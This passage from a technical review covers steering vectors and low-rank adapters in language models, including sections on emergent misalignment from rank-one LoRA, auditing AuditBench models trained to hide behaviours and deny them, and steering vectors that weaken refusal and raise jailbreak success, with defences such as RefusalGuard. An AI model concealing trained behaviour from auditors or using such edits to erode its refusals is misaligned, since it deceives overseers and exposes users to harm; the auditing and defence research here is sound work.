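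The constant vectors did much worse when the teacher was a model not produced by reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. The results depended on the size of the gap between teacher and student. Full training, LoRA and the vectors performed about equally well when the gap was small, but when it was large, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors.

The distance between the old behaviour and the new one therefore seems to matter more than the type of training. This fits the information argument if information is measured against the model's own probabilities, because a solution that is already likely under the model carries little information. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own solutions, so it tends to stay close to the old behaviour. Supervised data may be further from it, which may be why the constant vectors of Adila and colleagues performed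 worse than full fine-tuning on all four of their models.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* found a similar contrast in image generators. Constant vectors matched LoRA at reproducing the effects of reinforcement learning, but LoRA was detectably better at reproducing those of supervised fine-tuning. Vectors fitted to a model already trained with reinforcement learning missed part of that model's gain, but vectors trained directly with reinforcement learning exceeded it. The shortfall therefore came from the fitting, since a constant vector was flexible enough for the task.

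Cai and colleagues found that constant vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, even though the gradients there were about as large. LoRA and full training of the same late layers still worked. Cai and colleagues suggest that a constant vector relies on later layers to give it different effects in different contexts, and few layers remain near the output.

To test this, they replaced the constant with h + Bσ(Ah) at rank one, where σ is a gate between 0 and 1. The writing direction is still fixed, but the gate sets its strength for each token. This improved results at all four late layers they tried. A version with as many parameters but a constant in place of the gate did not reproduce the improvement. These two versions differ only in whether the strength depends on the state, so the comparison isolates the effect of that dependence. Raising the rank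 to 16 brought accuracy close to full training.

The gate is also easy to inspect, because it yields one number per token. Its values spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 in the lower and middle layers but clustered near 0 and 1 in the late layers, so there the filter was switching its edit on for some tokens and off for others.

### What the vectors contain

Sinii and colleagues interpreted their vectors with the logit lens, which compares a vector in the middle of a model with the vectors that score the vocabulary at the end. For each layer, they listed the 50 tokens with the highest cosine similarity to that layer's vector and asked OpenAI's o3 model to group them by topic. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, the list for layer 2 contained programming terms and names of people and places. The list for layer 17 had words such as "correctness", "necessity" and "confirmation", and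 the list for layer 30 had "because", "therefore" and "however".

This is thin evidence that the model checks its steps in the middle layers and links them near the end. Every vector has 50 nearest tokens, and a language model asked to find topics among them will usually find some. The comparison also ignores what later layers do to the vector. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters most at layer 2.

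The same team ran stronger tests in a later study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), training a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most single-layer vectors scored between 35% and 40% on the six benchmarks, compared with 42.9% for vectors at all layers and 43.8% for full training.

The vector at the last layer reached 29.4%. Only a rescaling and the vocabulary matrix follow it, so it favours the same tokens at every position. Its closest token is "To", with a cosine of 0.37. The last-layer vector in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had a cosine of only 0.12 with its closest token. A random vector in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the nearest of 128,256 randomly oriented token vectors.

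In Qwen, the vector mostly affected the first word of the answer. Raising a token's logit by a small amount δ raises its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest when p is near 1/2. To test whether the change to the first word causes the improvement, Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the untrained model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and adding it also improved accuracy.

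Their figures also suggest that much of the gain from full training needs no training. The untrained Qwen model scored 14.3% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as it does during training, and 24.8% when it always took the most probable token. Starting the answer with "To" added 10 to 11 points in that case as well, for a total of about 35%. These two changes cover roughly 70% of the distance from 14.3% to the 43.8% of full training. The untrained Llama model went from 11.7% to 21.5% when it took the most probable token, and full training raised it to 26.4%. Much of what a small adapter has to learn here may be to choose the most probable token more often and to start the answer well.

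The vector at the second-to-last layer passes through one more block, and Sinii and colleagues traced its path by adding it at different points inside that block. In Qwen, adding it after attention kept more than half of the gain. Adding it only to the values that one attention head reads restored the rest. The head does nothing complicated with it. Attention weights aⱼ sum to one, so if every token's value Vxⱼ has the same vector Vs added to it, the head outputs

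Σ aⱼ(Vxⱼ + Vs) = Σ aⱼVxⱼ + Vs.

The head's output is its usual output plus a constant, whatever the head attends to. The vector therefore acts mainly through the MLP and the vocabulary matrix. Besides "To", it favoured line breaks, Python comment markers and words such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution". In Llama, no single head accounted for the gain that came through attention. Vectors in the middle layers give some of the best results, but how they work is still unclear.

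### Rank-one adapters and emergent misalignment

A rank-one LoRA module with reading vector v and writing vector w adds w(v·x), scaled by a fixed multiplier, to the output of a weight matrix with input x. We can see when the adapter acts by listing the tokens where v·x is large, and see what it does by studying w. Cho and colleagues found a similar difference in function between encoder and decoder.

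The module amounts to a steering vector if v·x hardly varies, which can easily happen because typical states lie far from zero. Suppose v·x has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The constant part then makes up 100/104, or 96%, of the mean squared edit. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that a constant could replace LoRA at early layers, although with more variable results. The remaining 4% may still matter, because it contains everything in the edit that differs between tokens.

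Rank-one adapters have also helped researchers study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-one LoRA module and reported a sharp transition during training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment, training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers.

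The rank-one module did make the model misaligned, but its small size was offset by heavy scaling. Rao and colleagues set its LoRA α to 256, so with the usual multiplier of α/r, its output was multiplied by 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 version they also tested.

The transition was harder to reproduce. Rao and colleagues measured whether the module's vectors changed direction abruptly between nearby training steps. They found a sharp turn around step 200 of the first training phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment and did not recur in later phases. When they continued training on safe advice, about 40 examples were enough to realign the model, which then seemed to resist further misalignment. That resistance disappeared when they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones. They conclude that the effect is real but more sensitive to superficial features of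 the data than earlier work suggested.

The choice of layer also affects what a rank-one adapter learns. In a model with 48 layers, single adapters produced the most misalignment in the central layers, around layers 20 to 28. At layers 29 to 31, training could produce a small amount of bad advice, limited to the training topic. Above those layers, single rank-one adapters no longer worked. All of these adapters had the same rank, so low rank alone does not determine whether a model learns a narrow habit or a general one. When every layer had an adapter, switching off those in the first twelve and last twelve layers reduced misalignment by only about 25%, which also suggests that the middle layers matter most.

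### Cutting an update down to rank one

An auditor with both a fine-tuned model and its original can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keep only the largest singular component of each difference. Researchers tried this in 2026 on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The models had been trained with LoRA, first to show a behaviour and then not to admit to it. Most of the weight differences they examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the largest component contained much of the update.

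After truncation, some models described their hidden behaviour when asked general questions about themselves. The researchers gave 15 such answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85% to 98% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations, the figure was 18% to 38%, close to what other auditing tools achieve.

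One likely reason is that the second group of models admitted their behaviour only 10.5% of the time even before they were trained to deny it, compared with 59% for the models trained on documents. The method also did poorly on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts. In a separate model with 52 implanted biases, it found none at rank one, three at rank two and three at rank three.

The researchers propose that the largest component contains the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones contain the denial. They have not verified this, and there is no algebraic reason to expect it in general, because learned behaviours need not be perpendicular to each other as singular components are. Suppose one behaviour reads and writes along (1, 0), the other reads and writes along (1, 1)/√2, and both are equally strong. The largest component of their sum lies between them, 22.5 degrees from each,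 so keeping only that component keeps an equal mixture of the two.

Truncation also shrinks the whole update, which could weaken the denial on its own. Scaling down the full update to the same size without changing its rank would test that explanation.

### Sufficiency, dimension and mechanism

The success of a small adapter shows that a few trained numbers are enough to produce a behaviour. Separate evidence is needed to show either that the behaviour is low-dimensional, meaning that it depends on only a few directions of the state, or that training has found the model's own mechanism for it.

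An adapter with few trained parameters can still change the output in any number of directions. For example, if M is a fixed matrix of full rank, W + tM can change the output in every direction, even though t is the only trained number. In TinyLoRA, a less extreme example, 13 trained numbers change 196 weight matrices in up to two directions each.

A constant vector shifts every token along a single direction where it enters the model, but the tokens' shifts point in different directions in later layers. Sinii and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's shift and the average shift. It was at least 0.8 one layer further on and then declined, though it stayed above 0.3. At a cosine of 0.4, for example, only 16% of a shift's squared length lies along the average direction.

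More than one vector can succeed at the same task. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors, requiring each set to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. On science questions, the first set reached 67.5% and the eighth 62.0%. Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, so this result does not show that the behaviour has eight dimensions. For example, if later layers respond only to the sum of the first two coordinates, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have exactly the same effect. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors perpendicular to the original at layers 14 and 15 did not match its performance, so whether other directions work as well may depend on the model, the task and the training method.

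The evidence on mechanism is also mixed. In Qwen, the vectors at earlier layers change the final state in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, but the last-layer vector changes it in a quite different direction, with a cosine of about 0.21 with the earlier ones. A single trained vector can therefore reach the same reward in at least two ways, and full training may improve the model in a different way from both.

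Some results suggest that the vectors reflect structure in the original model. Sinii and colleagues moved vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version, where they produced 94% of the gain from vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version itself. Other transfers worked less well, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cai and colleagues found that different kinds of teacher led to vectors with similar directions. They also found that vectors for different sciences transferred better when the vectors were more alike, but this result is based on only six pairs of subjects.

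One would expect similar directions even if the model had never used them. A vector that starts at zero first moves along the average gradient, which depends only on the model, the data and the loss, so related models trained on similar data will tend to produce related vectors. Cai and colleagues also found that only 1% to 2% of the vectors' squared length lay in the top tenth of the states' principal components, where a random vector would have 10%. The vectors therefore mostly push states in directions along which the states normally vary little, though the model may still use those directions.

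To test whether the vector reflects the model's own mechanism, one would check whether the original model's hidden states move along it when the model reasons well without help, and whether its reasoning gets worse when that direction is removed. Research on emergent misalignment has come closer to such a test. Rao and colleagues cite work in which Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into separate features, to find features that resemble misaligned personas. Activating those features controlled emergent misalignment across several models and kinds of training. Because the features came from hidden states rather than the weights of a small adapter, this is better evidence about how the model itself produces the behaviour.

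## Effects of a filter beyond its training task

A filter trained for one purpose can harm a model's other behaviour, even if it only adds a constant vector. Three methods from May 2026 reduce the harm by limiting the directions the filter writes in, the tokens it edits, or the prompts it acts on. Each has a drawback, usually a loss of a few points of accuracy or a weaker intended effect. There is very little evidence on whether a lower rank also reduces side effects.

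The side effects are reversible, because removing the filter restores the original model exactly. *CRAFT* (2026), which uses LoReFT to learn a series of tasks, points out that tasks cannot interfere with one another through frozen weights. Training on a new task can still overwrite a filter that several tasks share, so the method adds a penalty that limits how far the filter drifts.

### Steering vectors and refusal

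*Steering Externalities* (2026) tested steering vectors learned from harmless data, such as vectors that make a model answer in JSON. In Llama and Gemma models, these vectors weakened refusal and made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) more successful. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards an unrelated trait raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%.

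In that audit, the damage correlated with the overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction. Subtracting the vector's component along the refusal direction consistently reduced the damage, so the overlap seems to be one cause. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead learns which direction to remove so that the remaining vector preserves safety and still steers.

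In general, the similarity between steering directions predicts side effects poorly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity explained at most 23% of these effects. One likely reason is that perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect on later layers.

### Keeping edits away from refusal directions

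A LoReFT edit lies in the r-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows of R, and training chooses that subspace to lower the task loss. If the task data contain nothing that the model should refuse, nothing in the loss discourages edits along the refusal directions. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for edits along them.

They first estimate a few refusal directions at each edited layer of the original model and keep these fixed. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. The training loss at one layer is then

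task loss + λ × average of ‖QQᵀ(h′ − h)‖²,

where the average runs over the edited tokens. With a single refusal direction (0, 0, 1), an edit of (3, 1, 2) adds 4λ to the loss, while an edit of (3, 1, 0) adds nothing. The filter can still write freely in all other directions, and λ = 0 gives ordinary LoReFT.

Varying λ on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct compares filters that differ only in the penalty. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, and utility is a score for ordinary tasks:

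| Penalty weight λ | Attack success (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary LoReFT) | 41 | 78.1 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 77.9 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77.2 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 76.4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 74.9 |

Attack success was 7% before training. At λ = 0.1, the penalty prevented most of the increase and lowered utility by 0.9 points. At λ = 0.5, it prevented all of the increase and lowered utility by 3.2 points.

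The effect seems to come from the choice of write directions. Asif and Amiri measured how much of the length of the task loss gradient, computed on harmful prompts at layer 16, lay in the refusal directions. Over 1,000 steps of ordinary LoReFT training, this share rose from 12% to 46%, but with the penalty it reached only 20%. Their analysis used four refusal directions, and a random vector in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have about √(4/4,096), or 3%, of its length in them. A useful control would be to penalise the total size of the edit instead, since a smaller edit might also do less harm.

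The main tests cover five models and compare RefusalGuard with LoRA and two other defences, Circuit Breaker and RepBend. When Asif and Amiri trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data (mathematics, medical questions or general instructions), attack success afterwards was 33% to 40% with LoRA and 3.5% to 5.5% with RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard's accuracy on the training task was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower than LoRA's. In a stress test with harmful training data, RefusalGuard again had the lowest attack success, but the model's GSM8K accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 76.0% for LoRA and 70.5% for RepBend. The penalty may not explain all of the gap with LoRA, because the two methods also differ in what they train.

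On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, attack success with RefusalGuard was lower after the harmful training (0.9%) than after training on mathematics (3.5%), although one would expect the opposite. On GSM8K, every method's exact-match score in the stress test is higher than its accuracy, although Asif and Amiri describe exact match as the stricter measure. These oddities make the size of the results less certain than their direction.

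The penalty covers only states from the training data, so the filter may still write along refusal directions on other prompts. Multiplying the decoder by I − QQᵀ would prevent this for every state. Adila and colleagues used the same kind of projection to separate a filter from LoRA. Neither the penalty nor the projection controls how later layers transform the edit, and Asif and Amiri cite evidence that perpendicular directions do not always have independent effects.

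### Editing only a few prompt tokens

The method in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* adds a constant vector to only four prompt tokens, the first two and the last two. The vector influences the answer mainly through attention, because later tokens attend to the edited ones. Training sets both the vector's direction and its scale, so the scale needs no tuning afterwards.

The researchers tested it on AxBench, a benchmark in which the model has to work a concept, such as references to programming constructs, into its answers. A language model judges how well each answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three and runs from 0 to 2. Each vector acts at one layer and has 72 training examples. There were 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen:

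| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector on all tokens, scale chosen afterwards | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Vector on all tokens, trained scale | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens, trained scale | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |

LoReFT scored lower than the prompt-only vector on both Gemma models, even though it can represent more than a constant vector. The researchers suspect that it learned irrelevant patterns from so few examples. They found that even rank-1 ReFT could overfit on Gemma2-2B, steering the model on the training instructions but not on new ones. But the LoReFT scores come from an earlier study, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

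To measure retained ability, they steered the models towards 50 concepts while the models solved problems from a condensed version of GSM8K. This test did not include LoReFT, so it can't show whether a low-rank filter preserves more or less than a vector. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
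| Vector on all tokens | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| The same at 80% of its scale | 16.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| The same at 50% of its scale | 33.6 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |

Halving the scale of the vector applied to all tokens raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.6% to 82.0%, slightly above its accuracy with the prompt-only vector. But it also made steering much weaker. In a test where Qwen was instructed to avoid the concept, the steering score fell from 0.91 to 0.15, compared with 0.71 for the prompt-only vector.

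Qwen's answers to the mathematics problems are the best evidence that token positions matter. At full scale, both vectors scored about 1.02 out of 2 for expressing the concept, but accuracy was 78.2% with the prompt-only vector and 6.6% with the other. On the Gemma models, some of the retained accuracy came from weaker steering. The prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and on Gemma2-2B editing four tokens gave a concept score of 0.33, compared with 1.18 for editing all of them.

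The number of edited prompt tokens matters too, even when the filter doesn't edit generated tokens. In a smaller test with ten concepts per model, the researchers also tried editing every prompt token but no generated tokens. On Gemma2-9B, this reached an overall score of 0.71, compared with 0.86 for editing all tokens and 0.92 for editing four prompt tokens. The order was the same on the other two models.

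The accuracy figures probably exaggerate the damage somewhat. Models steered toward programming concepts sometimes answered with Python code that would compute the right number, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong.

### Deciding when to edit

In *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) train several low-rank filters for the same layer and token, each with a residual path and an encoder bias. Each training example mainly updates the filter with the lowest loss on it, so the filters specialise. The right answer to a new prompt is unknown, so the method tries all the filters and uses the one that makes the model's prediction most confident.

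Before the chosen filter is applied, a gate determines whether to edit at all. A separate filter of rank 2 makes a small trial edit, and the method measures how far this moves the state at each later layer. If the median distance exceeds a threshold, the chosen filter acts at full strength. Otherwise, the model runs unedited. Unlike the threshold of a ReLU unit, which applies to one reading of the state, this gate depends on how the later layers respond. Yu and colleagues typically set the gate's threshold to reject about 90% of the control prompts they had labelled unsuitable for editing.

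They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against ReFT and three steering-vector methods. The method had the highest accuracy on all six on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On three of the models, they also removed the gate or replaced the set of filters with a single one. Each cell gives accuracy on TruthfulQA and then on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, in per cent:

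| Version | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7 / 65.9 | 39.8 / 80.9 | 44.0 / 83.5 |
| Several filters with gate | 61.8 / 66.6 | 67.9 / 81.6 | 81.9 / 84.2 |
| Several filters, no gate | 65.2 / 57.5 | 71.5 / 74.5 | 82.1 / 76.2 |
| One filter with gate | 45.8 / 66.2 | 52.3 / 81.2 | 55.6 / 83.9 |

The gate lowered the TruthfulQA score by 3.3 points with Llama, 3.6 with the smaller Qwen model and 0.2 with the larger one, but it prevented a loss of 7 to 9 points on MMLU. Gating therefore explains the retained ability here, while much of the gain on TruthfulQA comes from using several filters.

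A filter does not always need a gate to preserve general knowledge. The ReFT baseline edited every prompt, yet scored 66.0% on MMLU with Llama-3-8B, almost exactly the model's original score. It also raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 50.6%. The damage that the gate prevents may come from larger edits or from choosing filters by confidence. Running one of the method's own filters without a gate would help separate these explanations.

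Yu and colleagues also checked the gate on GSM8K, which they had not used to set the threshold. Llama-3-8B scored 77.4% without a filter, 74.5% with a threshold that rejected half of the unsuitable control prompts, and 77.4% with one that rejected 90%. The stricter threshold lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by only one point.

### Does a lower rank reduce side effects?

The results for the three methods do not test this. Neither Asif and Amiri nor Yu and colleagues report or vary the rank of their main filters, and the LoReFT scores on AxBench do not include a measure of how much of its ability the model retains.

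The closest measurement is of weight updates in image generators. *SPQR* (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained generators on harmless data using LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16, and found that higher ranks weakened safety more. A filter injected into a language model could behave differently, because it edits states directly and every later layer receives the result.

A theoretical argument also supports low rank. According to *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), a low-rank update can learn a new task and roughly preserve an old one if the new task needs few directions and the old one depends on many. The paper applies this to teaching reasoning models to refuse, on the grounds that reasoning is complex and refusal depends on only a few directions. But the same argument suggests that a model's existing refusal behaviour is poorly protected when a filter is trained on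 something else.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LoRA at rank 32 with a method that penalises changes to protected directions of the weights. LoRA retained less of the model's performance outside the training task, especially on Qwen2.5-7B, so limiting the rank was not a substitute for the penalty. Protecting more directions made Qwen forget less but also learn less. On Llama-3.1-8B, protecting too many removed improvements that would have carried over to other tasks.

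There is little algebraic reason to rely on low rank alone to limit a filter's side effects. The rank does not limit the size of an edit, and lowering it need not reduce the share of the edit that falls in sensitive directions. If a filter's writing directions are random, that share is the same on average at every rank. A trained filter with a lower rank writes in fewer directions, but they may be the ones that matter for refusal.

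Even very small edits can do great harm. Examples include constant vectors applied to all tokens and rank-one adapters that cause emergent misalignment. To test whether rank itself has an effect, one would train the same filter at several ranks, match the versions for task accuracy and edit size, and compare their refusal rates and performance on unrelated tasks.
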